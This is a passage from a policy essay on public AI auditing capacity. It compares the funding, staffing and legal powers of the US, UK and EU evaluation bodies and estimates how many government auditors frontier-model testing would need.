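The United States has most of the leading developers but one of the weaker public evaluators. Its centre, introduced earlier as CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year. That is less than the $15 million METR sought for 2026 and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would therefore be around $80 million.

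The centre also lacks stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of the centre's parent institute was running it as acting director, and the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre to report informally to that office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money.

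Either could turn out to be right, but the lack of publication is already a problem. If a public auditor doesn't publish, outsiders can't tell whether the model is safe or the report was suppressed. The government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models raises the same problem. The White House finished it in August but hadn't released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

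Some parts of the American system are growing. In July the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers should find it harder to train a model to the test if they have never seen the data. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, though Congress would still have to provide the money.

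The UK AI Security Institute has more money but was set up as a research body, not a regulator. It has needed developers to agree to give it access to their models, so a developer that expected a bad result could refuse.

The EU's position is nearly the reverse. The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the powers a direct auditor would need. The Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require access through an API or to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose the fines described earlier. But in 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at just over 125, and many of them work on promoting AI or on other parts of the law.

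Secret knowledge is the strongest reason for governments to run some tests themselves. A private biologist can tell whether a model's answer is correct, but may not know whether it fills a gap that has stopped real weapons programmes. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to test its models for nuclear risks, because the agency knows things about weapons that companies are not allowed to know. A government can also clear private auditors to see such material, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

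The number of auditors a government needs depends on how much auditing it does itself. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds if AI is as critical as nuclear power or aviation. They base this partly on scaling other regulators' staff to the AI industry's revenue, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. This method is shaky. Scaling from about 36 nuclear inspectors, of whom only 12 work on the cybersecurity programme, gives nearly 1,700 AI auditors, simply because nuclear cybersecurity is a tiny industry. The method would also double the number of auditors whenever AI revenue doubled, even if the same six companies released the same number of models.

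Counting the work itself is more reliable. Stein and colleagues assume that testing for a single threat can take up to a dozen people, and they usually allow a month for it. Suppose a government tests six developers for three threats: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The next table shows the staff it would need and what they would cost, assuming $400,000 per person per year, including computing and overheads.

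| Tests of each developer per year | Full-time staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | $7.2 million |
| Four | 72 | $28.8 million |

The American centre could just about afford to test each developer once a year if it did nothing else. Annual tests might be enough to check private auditors' work, but not to replace those auditors, because developers release models more than once a year. The British institute could afford either role. The US could test every developer each quarter for about $20 million more a year, a tiny fraction of what a single developer spends on training models.

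### Why supervising auditors takes expertise too

A government could instead license private auditors and leave the technical work to them. Some regulators that do this have very few staff. Stein and colleagues count fewer than 30 government staff each for radio devices and company accounts, though the second figure excludes the PCAOB's inspectors. Such regulators can also employ more generalists. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration assesses medical devices itself, and technical specialists make up more than 70% of its auditing teams.

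Radio device testing is easy to supervise because the tests are standardised. An official who has never built a transmitter can still check that a laboratory followed the procedure and that its equipment was accurate. Frontier AI has no such procedure. When an auditor reports finding no dangerous capability, an official has to judge whether the tests were good enough to find one, which is very hard for someone who has never tested a model.

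The supervisor needs the same knowledge to decide who gets a licence, to plant flaws that are neither obvious nor impossible to find, and to settle disputes when a developer says an alarm is false. Hadfield and Clark agree that their plan would reduce but not remove the difficulty of recruiting technical experts into government.

Officials learn most of this by doing audits. In several of the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies had continued access to information and learned enough from it to write clearer guidelines. Over time, private auditors could take over some of the work. Private firms don't always share what they learn, as with oil companies' research on climate change, so Stein and colleagues argue that governments should have a right to see both developers' and auditors' information.

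The US is doing this in the opposite order, asking companies to hire private auditors before its own centre has the staff to judge those auditors. It could still audit a few of the same models as the private auditors this winter and compare the results. If the government and private teams work separately and keep reaching the same answer on a test, that test is probably ready to hand over. If they keep disagreeing, as they probably will at first on biological weapons, the government should keep running the test itself.
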